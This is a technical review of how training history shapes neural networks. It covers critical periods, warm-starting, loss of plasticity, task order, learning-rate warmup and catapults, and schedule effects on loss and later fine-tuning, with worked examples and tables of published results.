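The networks in the blur experiment trained on equal numbers of sharp pictures, but at different learning rates. The rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch. The control network trained on its first sharp pictures at the full rate. A network that began with 100 epochs of blurred pictures started on sharp ones at 0.05 × 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0024, which is a twentieth of the initial rate. This difference alone could account for some of the apparent damage.

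To test whether the falling learning rate explained the critical period, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant rate of 0.001. A critical period still appeared, over a longer time scale, so the falling rate can't be the whole explanation. But 0.001 is lower than the rate the original networks still had after 100 epochs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high rate would have allowed the networks to recover.

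In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the blur result with ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, then almost closed the accuracy gap by resetting the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 when the sharp pictures arrived. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs, when the normal schedule would still have used a much higher rate, gave worse results than not restarting.

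Achille and colleagues wrote that no amount of additional training could overcome the damage. That claim now looks too strong, since it held for training at low learning rates. Their moving-window result holds up better, because a network trained on blurred images later had a lower learning rate left for its recovery and was still damaged less. The early epochs must therefore matter for some reason other than the learning rate.

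Pawlak also tried milder and more selective defects. Changes in brightness or colour saturation did not measurably reduce final accuracy, while moderate pixelation and glass-like distortion each reduced it by more than 2 percentage points. When only some of the ten classes had defective pictures early on, the finished network confused those classes with others. Its overall accuracy could remain high, so a developer who checked only that figure would probably miss the damage. Pawlak found that resetting the learning rate was less effective against this kind of damage.

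### Fisher information and lost plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep changing usefully under further training. Achille and colleagues explained critical periods as a loss of plasticity, and they tracked it with a quantity called Fisher information. If a network with weights w gives answer y the probability p_w(y|x) for input x, the total Fisher information in its weights is

tr(F) = average of ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

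where the average runs over the training inputs and over answers drawn from the network's own probabilities. When it is large, a small change in the weights alters the outputs a great deal. Achille and colleagues therefore treat it as a measure of how strong the network's working connections are.

In normal training, the Fisher information rose steeply in the first epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. A network trained on sharp images had most of its Fisher information in the middle layers, whereas blur shifted it to the top layers. Much of it moved back if the blur ended early, but the distribution hardly changed if the blur ended late. Achille and colleagues picture training as a passage through narrow, steep parts of the loss into a wide valley, which the network cannot leave if the data change after it gets there.

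The layer results describe the damage well, but the rise and fall of total Fisher information is weaker evidence of lost plasticity, because a model with low Fisher information can still respond strongly to new data. For example, suppose a model with one weight, w, gives the first of two answers the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at w = 0 to less than 0.007 at w = 5 because the model has become confident. If the data then contradicted the model, the gradient would be 0.99 in size, close to its maximum, and the weight would move readily.

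### Critical periods in linear networks

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023), which shares two authors with the original study, reports critical periods in much simpler networks, whose layers only multiply by a matrix. These networks have no units that can fall silent, and they were trained at a constant learning rate, which rules out several possible causes.

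The task was to fill in a 100 by 100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. The network represented the table as the product W = W_D···W₁, where D is the number of layers. The tables had low rank, meaning they combined only a few independent patterns. Each network trained first on a table of rank 10, then for 30,000 epochs on another of rank 5. Training a two- or three-layer network for long enough on the first table made it worse at filling in the second, and the effect was larger with three layers.

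The one-layer network showed no effect, but this is limited evidence because training a single matrix updates only the observed entries. The network therefore never learns to fill in the others, whatever its training history.

The mathematics shows where the effect comes from. Let σ_r be the strength of the r-th pattern in the network's table (its singular value). When training starts from small weights, this strength changes at the rate

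dσ_r/dt = −D · σ_r^(2 − 2/D) · u_rᵀ ∇L(W) v_r

where u_r and v_r describe the shape of the pattern and ∇L(W) is the gradient of the loss. For three layers the exponent is 4/3, so a pattern of strength 0.01 grows about 460 times more slowly than one of strength 1 under the same pull. A fresh network picks up strong patterns one after another and leaves the rest near zero, which suits a table of low rank. A network that has spent a long time on the first task already has ten strong patterns. It can fit the new entries by adjusting all ten and never find the simpler answer.

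The harm disappeared when the first table had rank 2 or 5. It also disappeared when the network saw 3,000 or 4,000 entries, probably because of the number of free parameters. A 100-by-100 table of rank r has r(200 − r) free parameters, or 1,900 for rank 10. A rank-10 table can therefore come close to fitting 2,000 entries of almost any table, but not 3,000, so the larger sets of final data rule out the old solution.

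This complicates the Fisher account, because the linear networks could still change and did so when the data required it. The early phase mattered only where the later data allowed several solutions. The same underspecification let equally accurate BERT models differ in how they handled grammar. If this holds in language models, safety text that appears only early in pretraining should mainly affect behaviour that later text does not determine. Both explanations could be partly right for image classifiers. Repeating the blur experiment with many more sharp pictures would help separate them, because the linear account predicts that the damage would shrink.

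Kleinman and colleagues also built a linear network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. Blocking one pathway for the first 15 epochs caused the other to do most of the learning, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. Blocking it from epoch 100 to 115 had a negligible effect. In every case the complete network ended with the same outputs, so early blocking changed only how much each pathway contributed to them.

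### Regularisation that starts late

A temporary lack of regularisation can act like a defect in the data. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied when they applied weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. With weight decay throughout, the error was 5%. When weight decay started 50 epochs late, the error was 7%, although both networks finished training under the same loss function. Stopping weight decay after 100 of the 200 epochs did not measurably increase the error.

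Golatkar and colleagues then applied weight decay for only 50 epochs, at different times. The last column below is calculated from their learning-rate schedule.

| Weight decay applied | Gain in test accuracy over none (points) | Share of a full run's total decay |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs 0–50 | 1.92 | 78% |
| Epochs 25–75 | 1.39 | 37% |
| Epochs 50–100 | 0.24 | 17% |

At each step, weight decay shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a fixed coefficient. The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so the first 50 epochs accounted for 78% of the shrinkage in a full run. A network that started weight decay 50 epochs late therefore also received only about 22% of the normal total. Golatkar and colleagues found similar results with a learning rate that dropped in steps every 60 epochs, but most of the shrinkage came early there too. Their test with a constant learning rate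 was inconclusive because those networks had almost twice the usual error. The experiments show that late weight decay with the same coefficient can't replace early weight decay, but not that timing would still matter if the total shrinkage were equal.

The timing of data augmentation (random cropping and mirroring of the training images) mattered much less. Applying it for 50 epochs helped about equally no matter when in training those epochs came.

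These runs also cast doubt on Fisher information as a measure of damage. Its peak value during training correlated strongly with final test accuracy (0.92), but its value at the end did not (0.29). Networks with higher peaks were more accurate here, whereas in the blur experiments the damaged networks had more Fisher information. Golatkar and colleagues suggest that both too much and too little may be harmful. That could be true, but it predicts little unless someone can state the right amount in advance.

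Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, used the critical period to shorten training. They tracked how far the weights had turned from their initial direction, and treated the critical period as over once the rate of turning fell to a set threshold. Until then they trained on three randomly altered copies of each image, and afterwards on at most one. This reduced training time by up to 60% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

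### Starting from a network trained on half the data

Sound early data can also do harm when they are only part of the training set. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks to convergence on a random half of a training set and then on all of it. Developers call this a warm start, a natural way to save work when new data keep arriving. For comparison, they trained new networks on the full set from random weights, a fresh start. The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out images, with the fresh start first and the warm start second. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and SGD and Adam are two common optimizers.

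| Data and optimizer | ResNet-18 | Three-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 56.2 / 51.7 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 40.5 / 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0 / 74.4 | 39.4 / 36.1 | 33.8 / 33.3 |
| SVHN, SGD | 89.4 / 87.5 | 76.5 / 75.4 | 28.0 / 28.0 |
| SVHN, Adam | 93.6 / 93.5 | 76.7 / 69.4 | 22.4 / 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 18.2 / 15.5 | 10.3 / 9.4 | 16.9 / 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4 / 35.0 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 10.2 / 9.9 |

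The warm-started ResNets lost up to 6.4 points, even though they had more training in total and fitted the training data just as well. In ResNet-18, a few epochs on the half set were enough to cause some harm. Logistic regression was barely affected. Its loss has a single minimum, so training should reach the same solution from any starting point. The linear networks trained first on 1,000 entries of a table and then on all 1,500 also filled in the rest less accurately than networks trained on all 1,500 from the start.

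Ash and Adams found batch sizes and learning rates that closed the gap. But with those settings, the warm-started networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had recovered by discarding what they learned in the first phase. Pawlak found much the same with a first phase of only 1,000 pictures, where resetting the learning rate to 0.1 removed the gap completely.

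The remedy that Ash and Adams propose keeps more of the earlier work. Before each new phase, they shrink every weight and add a little random noise:

new weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

In a simple network with L layers and no bias terms or normalisation, shrinking every weight by a factor λ (between 0 and 1) multiplies the final scores by λ^L. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the network becomes less certain. Suppose a network has three layers and two possible answers, the correct answer leads by 5, and λ = 0.6. The lead falls to 5 × 0.216 = 1.08, and the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.993 to 0.75. This training example's pull on the scores, which is one minus that probability, becomes about 38 times as large.

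Old examples then contribute to the gradient again in the next phase. In an ordinary warm start, new examples produce far larger gradients than old ones, and Ash and Adams think this imbalance causes much of the harm. When a ResNet received CIFAR-10 in installments of 1,000 images, λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch each time, with much less training.

Pretraining can still be useful. Ash and Adams also trained networks on one dataset and then another, and found that the earlier training often helped when the second dataset was small, but that training from scratch frequently did better when the second dataset was large enough.

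### Long training and the ability to learn

Related research on loss of plasticity examines whether a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning something new. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some researchers use the term to mean that the network can no longer fit new training data, while others mean that it fits the data but generalises worse. The warm-started ResNets had only the second problem.

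The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction. *FIRE* (2026), which presents a method for restoring plasticity, takes it as fact that linear networks do not lose plasticity, yet Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in linear networks. Those networks generalised poorly to entries they had not seen. A network's training history can affect how it generalises even when it can still fit whatever data it receives.

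Growing weights are one suspected cause. Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, counter the growth by multiplying each layer's weights, after every step, by

c = [λ × initial size + (1 − λ) × current size] / current size

If a layer has doubled in size and λ = 0.01, then c = 0.995. With matching changes to the bias terms, the scaling does not change the predicted class. In warm-start tests, ordinary weight penalties helped small networks but not the larger VGG-16, while shrinking and perturbing had roughly the opposite effect. Rescaling did about as well as the alternatives or better at every network size.

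Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens of each language, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They reset the optimizer at each change of language, so any lasting effect had to be in the weights.

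Most of the larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster with each cycle, but eventually all of them slowed down. The two smallest slowed after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The changes were small. Even the largest model had gained only a little over 1.5% before its decline. For a model with P weights, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the decline begins after

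T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

language periods. For a billion weights this gives about 360 periods, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to three times the size of their largest model, though it agrees with an earlier report that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Three of the smaller models also slowed down when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the slowdown. However, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports less loss of plasticity when tasks change gradually, which favours smooth transitions between data mixtures. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not identify the cause of the slowdown. Weight size, inactive units and poorly functioning attention heads all changed over training, but none of them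 consistently tracked the decline. They measured only how fast a model learns a language, so it remains unclear whether long pretraining also makes unwanted behaviour harder to train away.

### Two tasks in opposite orders

The experiments so far mostly compare a good training history with a worse one. Mutlu's reversed-order experiment compared two equally good histories. One network in each pair learned the digits 0–4 first, and the other learned 5–9 first. Their representations still differed after 50,000 shared training steps on all ten digits.

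The difference score in this experiment comes from CKA, the measure of similarity between representations. Take one layer and record its values for the same test images in both networks. Put them in tables X and Y with one row per image, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Mutlu averages the CKA of two layers, the second convolutional one and the first fully connected one, and subtracts the result from 1. If the two layers have CKA values of 0.90 and 0.82, the score is 0.14.

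In a larger set of 20 pairs with a shorter shared phase, 16 pairs counted as equal in performance within 10,000 steps, meaning that both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. At that stage the difference score averaged 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153), and the two networks in a pair disagreed on about 3% of images.

Mutlu ran two controls. In one, the first two tasks were upright digits and digits turned by 90 degrees, so both contained all ten labels. The score was 0.162 when performance matched, which means the effect does not depend on learning separate sets of labels. The other control replaced the ordinary units, which pass on no gradient when their input is negative, with "leaky" units, which pass on a little. After 50,000 shared steps, the score was 0.155 with ordinary units and 0.115 with leaky ones. It was lower with leaky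 units in all five pairs, but with so few pairs this could still be chance (p = 0.097).

Neither control changes only the random noise, for example by reshuffling the batches within each task, so it is unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from reversing the order.

A further test in the same study suggests that the order itself had an effect. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 shared steps and trained a new linear classifier on each network's features, with 50 labelled images per digit. Features from the networks that had learned 0–4 first gave better results in 15 of 20 pairs, by 0.5 points on average. Random noise would not be expected to favour one order. The advantage was small, however, and with 500 images per digit it shrank to 0.09 points, well within the 0.5-point margin that Mutlu had set in advance for practical equality. Both orders left the necessary information in the network,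 but learning 0–4 first made it slightly easier to use when labels were scarce.

*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) shows more clearly how such differences can last. The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on either task A or task B and then on task C. They described the weights by a set of numbers and separated those that affect the loss from those that do not. After training on task C, the numbers that affect the loss had converged to the same values in both networks. The others remained different because the loss on task C does not depend on them.

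Mutlu's experiments used handwritten digits and one small network without normalisation layers, and only five pairs had the long shared phase. They also used no weight decay, which may matter more than the network's size.

### How fast networks forget their initial weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how long the scale of a network's initial weights continues to affect its test accuracy. They multiplied the random initial weights of ResNet-9 by 25 different factors, trained ten seeds for each factor on CIFAR-10, and took the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy. A gap near zero means that the initial scale no longer affects accuracy, though it may still affect the network in other ways.

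| Training method (batch size 128) | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Standard recipe: SGD, learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay, augmentation | 0.0 |

In the first row, every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged. The standard recipe eliminated the gap and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

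A network with two weights shows why weight decay has this effect. Suppose its output is u·v·x and the desired output is x. Under very small gradient steps, u² − v² never changes. A network that starts at u = v = 0.1 ends at u = v = 1, and one that starts at u = 2, v = 0 ends near u = 2.06, v = 0.49. Both give the right output, but their final weights depend on where they started. Weight decay of strength λ makes u² − v² shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time, so the two networks drift towards the same solution.

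Das and colleagues conclude that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of forgetting. For weight decay, they propose multiplying the coefficient by the sum of the learning rates over the run. When this product was 0.94, the gap was still 17.4 points, and at 4.7 it was below 1 point. For the randomness of small batches, they use the sum of squared learning rates divided by the batch size, which is tiny when the learning rate is low. They derive these formulas for very simple networks and use them only as a guide for real ones.

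The guide fits several of the earlier results. Ash and Adams used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the same values at which Das and colleagues found the longest memory under SGD. Pawlak removed most of the damage by raising the learning rate. Early training therefore seems to have large effects mainly when learning rates are low and regularisation is weak, so a developer who uses high rates and strong regularisation should expect smaller effects, at least on accuracy.

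Accuracy captures only part of what a network learns, though. Mutlu's networks also matched in accuracy but had different representations. In the instability analysis by Frankle and colleagues, two copies of ResNet-20 had nearly equal error but an 82-point barrier between them. A training recipe can remove the effect of initial scale on accuracy while chance still determines which solution a run reaches. Das and colleagues studied only image classifiers on one dataset and name larger-scale systems, including language models, among the most pressing cases to test next.

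Their formulas suggest a check on the reversed-order experiment that takes little compute. Mutlu's shared phase had no weight decay, so the first quantity was zero throughout. The second was 50,000 × 0.05² / 128, or about 1 ignoring momentum, and Das and colleagues still saw a gap of 9.7 points when it was 4.7. On these figures, the lasting difference is unsurprising. A weight decay of 0.002 would bring the first quantity to 5 over the same number of steps. If the two histories still left different representations after that, the case for lasting path dependence would be considerably stronger.

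## Learning-rate warmup and other settings changed during training

Developers change some settings while a model trains, above all the learning rate. Warmup is the initial rise from near zero to the peak rate. Two runs can end at the same learning rate after very different schedules. Shortening warmup may change the finished model if warmup steers training towards a different solution, but it should matter little if warmup only stops runs from failing.

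### The largest stable step

The calculation that showed how a small difference between two copies can grow also gives an upper limit on the learning rate. If the loss has constant curvature λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the weight gets closer to the minimum only if η is below 2/λ. At η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 halves the distance at every step, with the weight landing on alternate sides of the minimum. A curvature of 30 doubles the distance at every step, so after ten steps it is 1,024 times as large.

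A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits how high the learning rate can be. Sharpness changes during training, so a rate that is safe at step 5,000 may be far too high at step 1.

Crossing the limit does not always ruin a run. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, describe how training can recover, in a sequence that researchers call a catapult:

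1. The learning rate or the sharpness rises until the run reaches the limit.
2. The weights swing from side to side in the sharpest direction, each time further, and the loss jumps.
3. The large swings push the network towards flatter regions, so the sharpness falls.
4. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings die down and the loss falls again.

They use a simplified model with two equations. Here x is the distance from the valley floor in the sharpest direction, a is the sharpness's own tendency to rise or fall, and b is the strength of the push towards flatter regions:

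new x = (1 − ηλ) × x

new λ = λ + η(a − bx²)

Suppose η = 0.1, so the limit on λ is 20, and let a = 0 and b = 10. A run that starts at λ = 21 and x = 0.5 is just over the limit. After four steps the size of x has grown to 0.62, but λ has fallen to 19.7. The swings then shrink, and λ settles at about 17.8. The run has returned to the valley floor at a flatter place. If the developer now lowers the learning rate, λ stays at 17.8, so a brief period at a high rate has had a lasting effect. In a real network a is rarely zero, and the sharpness may climb again.

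### What warmup does

Kalra and Barkeshli trained image classifiers and small transformers with many combinations of peak learning rate and warmup length. Some networks, including standard transformers, start in a flat region where sharpness tends to rise. Warmup raises the learning rate η at the same time, which lowers the limit 2/η, so the sharpness soon reaches it. Each catapult then lowers the sharpness, which rises again, and this cycle keeps it close to 2/η for the rest of warmup. Other networks, such as ResNets with the usual initial weights, start in a sharp region and flatten on their own. They have only occasional catapults, and a slow enough warmup may avoid them.

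A longer warmup delays and softens the catapults in networks that flatten by themselves. In networks that sharpen, the catapults are also milder because the learning rate rises more slowly, but the run reaches the limit at a lower learning rate. Suppose the sharpness starts at 10 and rises by 0.01 per step, while the learning rate rises steadily to 0.1. With a warmup of 2,000 steps, the run crosses the limit after about 1,560 steps, at a learning rate of 0.078. With a warmup of 8,000 steps, it crosses after about 3,530, at 0.044.

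These differences had little effect on final test accuracy. Except near the point where training failed, accuracy depended mainly on the peak rate and only slightly on warmup length. Networks that started in a sharp region did better with warmup because it let them train at higher peak rates. Networks that started in a flat region could reach their best accuracy without warmup, which only widened the range of rates that worked.

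Warmup matters more for Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so that stability depends on a sharpness rescaled in the same way. With Adam's common settings the stability limit is 38/η, or 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001, but in one network trained at that rate the rescaled sharpness started at around a million. The resulting catapults can also slow later training, because a spike in Adam's running average of squared gradients makes later steps smaller. If the average keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, a single gradient 1,000 times the normal size raises it about a thousandfold. Although the average's half-life is only 693 steps, the excess then takes about 6,900 steps to shrink to the normal level.

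*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compares warmup lengths in a language model with 100 million weights, before and after the learning rate decays. The ranking of warmup lengths by loss stayed mostly the same after decay, and where it changed, longer warmups moved up. The comparison used a single seed, so the smaller differences might not recur with other seeds.

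### Whether warmup changes the solution

Warmup can lead to a different solution even when accuracy is similar. Frankle and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with and without warmup, using the same peak learning rate of 0.1 and the same later drops. The full networks had almost the same accuracy, but the difference was large after pruning.

In this kind of pruning, the researcher trains a network, removes the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, resets the others to their initial values and trains again. The researcher repeats this cycle until few weights are left, in this case 1.5%. For comparison, Frankle and colleagues also tried giving the pruned network new random weights and, separately, removing weights at random.

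| VGG-16 test accuracy | Without warmup | With warmup |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Pruned, original initial weights | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| Pruned, new random weights | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Weights removed at random | 89.4% | 90.1% |

Pruning lowered performance by 2.8 points without warmup but by only 0.2 points with it. Without warmup, the original initial weights were no better than new ones, but with warmup they performed 2.5 points better. In the instability analysis, copies of the pruned networks trained from the same initial weights stayed connected only with warmup.

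This is evidence that warmup affects more than the risk of failure, but it is not evidence that the two full networks had learned different rules. Every round of retraining used the same schedule as the full network, so warmup may have just made the small networks easier to train. The warmup was also extremely long, lasting 30,000 of 63,000 steps, and the learning rate first dropped at step 32,000. If the rate rose linearly during warmup, its sum over all steps was only about 56% of the sum without warmup. A low rate throughout had a similar effect. With a peak of 0.01 and no warmup, the pruned network scored 0.1 points lower than the full one. The benefit may therefore come from smaller early updates in general.

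The same study's ResNet-20 comparison cannot settle this, because the version with warmup also had a lower peak learning rate (0.03 instead of 0.1). Measuring the loss barrier between VGG-16 networks trained with and without warmup would not settle it either. Copies of an untrained VGG-16 end up in different valleys when only their data order differs, so a barrier would appear even if warmup had no effect. A better test would compare the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, averaged over many seeds.

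There is clearer evidence that catapults can determine which solution training reaches, at least in very small networks. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared gradient descent with and without momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Both methods used warmup. The task was to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 50 examples, so many solutions fitted the data perfectly. Plain gradient descent found poor solutions when the initial weights were large. With momentum, the test error also rose with the size of the initial weights, but beyond a certain size the error dropped almost to zero. At that size, training went through one large catapult, which took it to a much flatter solution.

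A two-weight network shows how momentum does this. Its loss is ½u²v² for positive u, so every point with v = 0 is a minimum, with sharpness u². Phunyaphibarn and colleagues started at u = 10 with v almost zero and chose a learning rate that put the stability limit at 99.5, just below the starting sharpness of 100. Under plain gradient descent, v oscillated until u had shrunk enough for the run to settle. With momentum, the sharpness fell 3.9 times as far, because u kept shrinking after the run was stable again.

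They also switched one run from momentum to plain gradient descent when the sharpness crossed the limit. That run reached a flatter solution than one that used plain gradient descent throughout. The two runs had the same final settings and fitted the data equally well, so this is a simple case of path dependence. Momentum also produced deeper catapults in larger networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10. Catapults also occurred without warmup, at a constant learning rate, when a run started near a minimum with sharpness slightly above the limit. The experiments therefore show what can happen when sharpness crosses the limit, and warmup is only one way to cause that.

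### High learning rates and the order of learning

A high learning rate early in training can also change which patterns a network learns first. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, tested this by adding a small patch of pixels to CIFAR-10 images. The patch indicated the image's class, but patches for different classes were very similar, so a network had to detect fine differences to use them. Of the training images, 20% had no patch, 64% had one, and 16% contained only a patch.

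Li and colleagues trained one network at a learning rate of 0.1 for 30 epochs and then at 0.004 for another 30. They trained a second network at 0.004 for all 60 epochs. These two networks had identical data and settings in the second half of training. They also trained a third network at 0.004 throughout, but added random noise to its internal values and reduced that noise after epoch 30.

| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy on mixed pictures |
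|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.1, then 0.004 | 87.6% | 95.4% |
| Rate 0.004 throughout | 69.9% | 92.8% |
| Rate 0.004 throughout, with early noise | 81.4% | 94.4% |

The low-rate network learned the patch almost at once. After that, pictures with a patch produced little loss, so the network learned little from them about the objects they showed. In effect, it learned objects mainly from the 10,000 pictures without patches. At the high rate, the random variation between steps was too large for the network to pick up the fine differences between patches, so it had to learn the objects. It learned the patches after the rate fell, without forgetting the objects.

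Other runs support this explanation. A low-rate network trained only on 10,000 clean pictures reached 65%, close to the 69.9% above, while one trained on all 50,000 pictures without patches reached 83%. A high-rate network trained on the same 50,000 clean pictures reached 90%, so about 7 of the 18 points between the two schedules would probably have appeared without any patches.

Too little training is probably not the main reason the low-rate network did worse, although its total learning rate was only a thirteenth of the other's. The network with noise had an equally low learning rate, yet it recovered 11.5 of the 17.7 missing points. Li and colleagues also proved that a simplified two-layer network generalises worse when trained at a low rate, even when the training loss becomes very small.

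This is one of the clearest cases of path dependence from a training setting, because the effect was large even though the two runs shared their final settings for 30 epochs. The gap was only 2.5 points on pictures like those in training, so a developer who lowered the initial learning rate and tested only on such pictures could miss a much greater reliance on a shortcut. But the patch was artificial, and Li and colleagues tuned its strength so that its effect would differ between the two learning rates.

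### Predicting loss from the whole schedule

In language models, researchers have mostly studied the effect of the schedule on loss. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, developed a formula that predicts the loss at step t from every learning rate up to that step:

L(t) = L₀ + A × S(t)^(−α) − D(t)

S(t) is the sum of all learning rates so far, including warmup, and L₀, A and α are constants. D(t) is the extra benefit of lowering the rate:

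D(t) = B × sum over earlier steps k of (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × Gₖ(t)

Gₖ(t) starts near 0 when the rate drops at step k and approaches 1 as training continues, so the benefit of each drop builds gradually. Luo and colleagues fitted the constants to at most three runs and could then accurately predict the loss under schedules of other shapes. They also used the formula to design a schedule that gave a 400-million-weight model a lower final loss than the widely used cosine schedule, in which the rate falls along a smooth curve.

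According to the formula, loss depends on past learning rates, but this dependence fades as training continues. Suppose two runs have the same peak rate of 0.0003 and the same final rate of 0.00003, but one drops at step 10,000 and the other at step 50,000. Once both drops have had their full effect, D is the same in both runs. Their sums of learning rates still differ by 10.8, but this difference affects the predicted loss less as both sums grow. With enough further training at the final rate, the predicted losses converge. If a schedule ends at zero, learning stops before this happens. Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to schedules with a fixed warmup and no later increases in the rate, so it cannot predict the effect of changing the warmup.

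In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some training histories that look different are nearly equivalent. They defined the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the size (norm) of a weight matrix. A rate of 0.001 with a norm of 50 therefore has the same effective value as a rate of 0.002 with a norm of 100. They trained models with very different learning rates and norms but the same effective rate at every step. Across 26 comparisons, on models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, the loss curves typically differed by only 0.0025. By comparison, retraining one model with a different seed for the initial weights made a difference of 0.011, and retraining it with a different data order made a difference of 0.016.

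Weight decay also affected loss mostly by changing the effective learning rate, which is the size of the steps relative to the weights. When Liu and colleagues removed weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to keep the effective rate unchanged, the loss curve stayed within 0.005 of the original on average. The match was less precise when the learning rate and weight norm fluctuated quickly, or when the researchers removed certain normalisation layers. Changes in relative step size may also partly explain why early weight decay helped more than late weight decay in the image-classifier experiments.

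Neither result shows that the models themselves are alike. Yang and Park's small transformers also had similar losses but differed widely in how well they generalised. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026), which tests a related law on a 300-million-weight model, notes that the effects of scheduling, randomness and representation learning are hard to separate using the loss curve alone.

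### Learning-rate decay and later fine-tuning

Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining reduces the loss, but it can leave a model that benefits less from fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights under several learning-rate schedules. They then fine-tuned each model on the same set of example answers, trying many learning rates and keeping the best. Without decay, the loss after pretraining was 0.071 higher for the smaller model and 0.127 higher for the larger than under the best decaying schedule. After fine-tuning, the models without decay scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher, respectively.

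An advantage of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the same pattern appeared in all six settings they tried, including a 1-billion-weight model trained on 2 trillion tokens, where the advantage was 0.7 points.

Some of their runs also had a stage of training on selected data between pretraining and fine-tuning. The runs in the table all ended this stage at a learning rate of zero and differed only in their pretraining schedules. Scores are in points relative to the best schedule that included decay. The tests before and after fine-tuning were different, so those columns are not directly comparable.

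| Pretraining schedule | 1B, before fine-tuning | 1B, after | 8B, before fine-tuning | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant after warmup | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Constant, then a short decay to 10% of peak | −1.7 | −1.3 | −5.6 | −1.1 |
| Steady decay to 10% of peak | −3.3 | −3.8 | −9.0 | −3.7 |
| Cosine decay to 10% of peak | −3.1 | −3.7 | −10.1 | −4.1 |

After fine-tuning, the models pretrained with steady or cosine decay scored 2.3 to 3.8 points lower than those pretrained at a constant rate, although all had reached the same final rate. Keeping the rate constant through the middle stage as well gave the best results, at +0.8 and +1.1. However, the decayed models began the middle stage at a tenth of the peak rate, so they may have scored lower because they learned less from the new data, and not because they had become harder to change.

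*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a comparison that avoids this problem. The researchers took models whose learning rates had decayed by different amounts, raised the rates to a set value and trained the models on new text. The models whose rates had decayed less still reached a lower loss on it, so raising the rate did not undo the effect of the earlier decay, at least within that amount of training.

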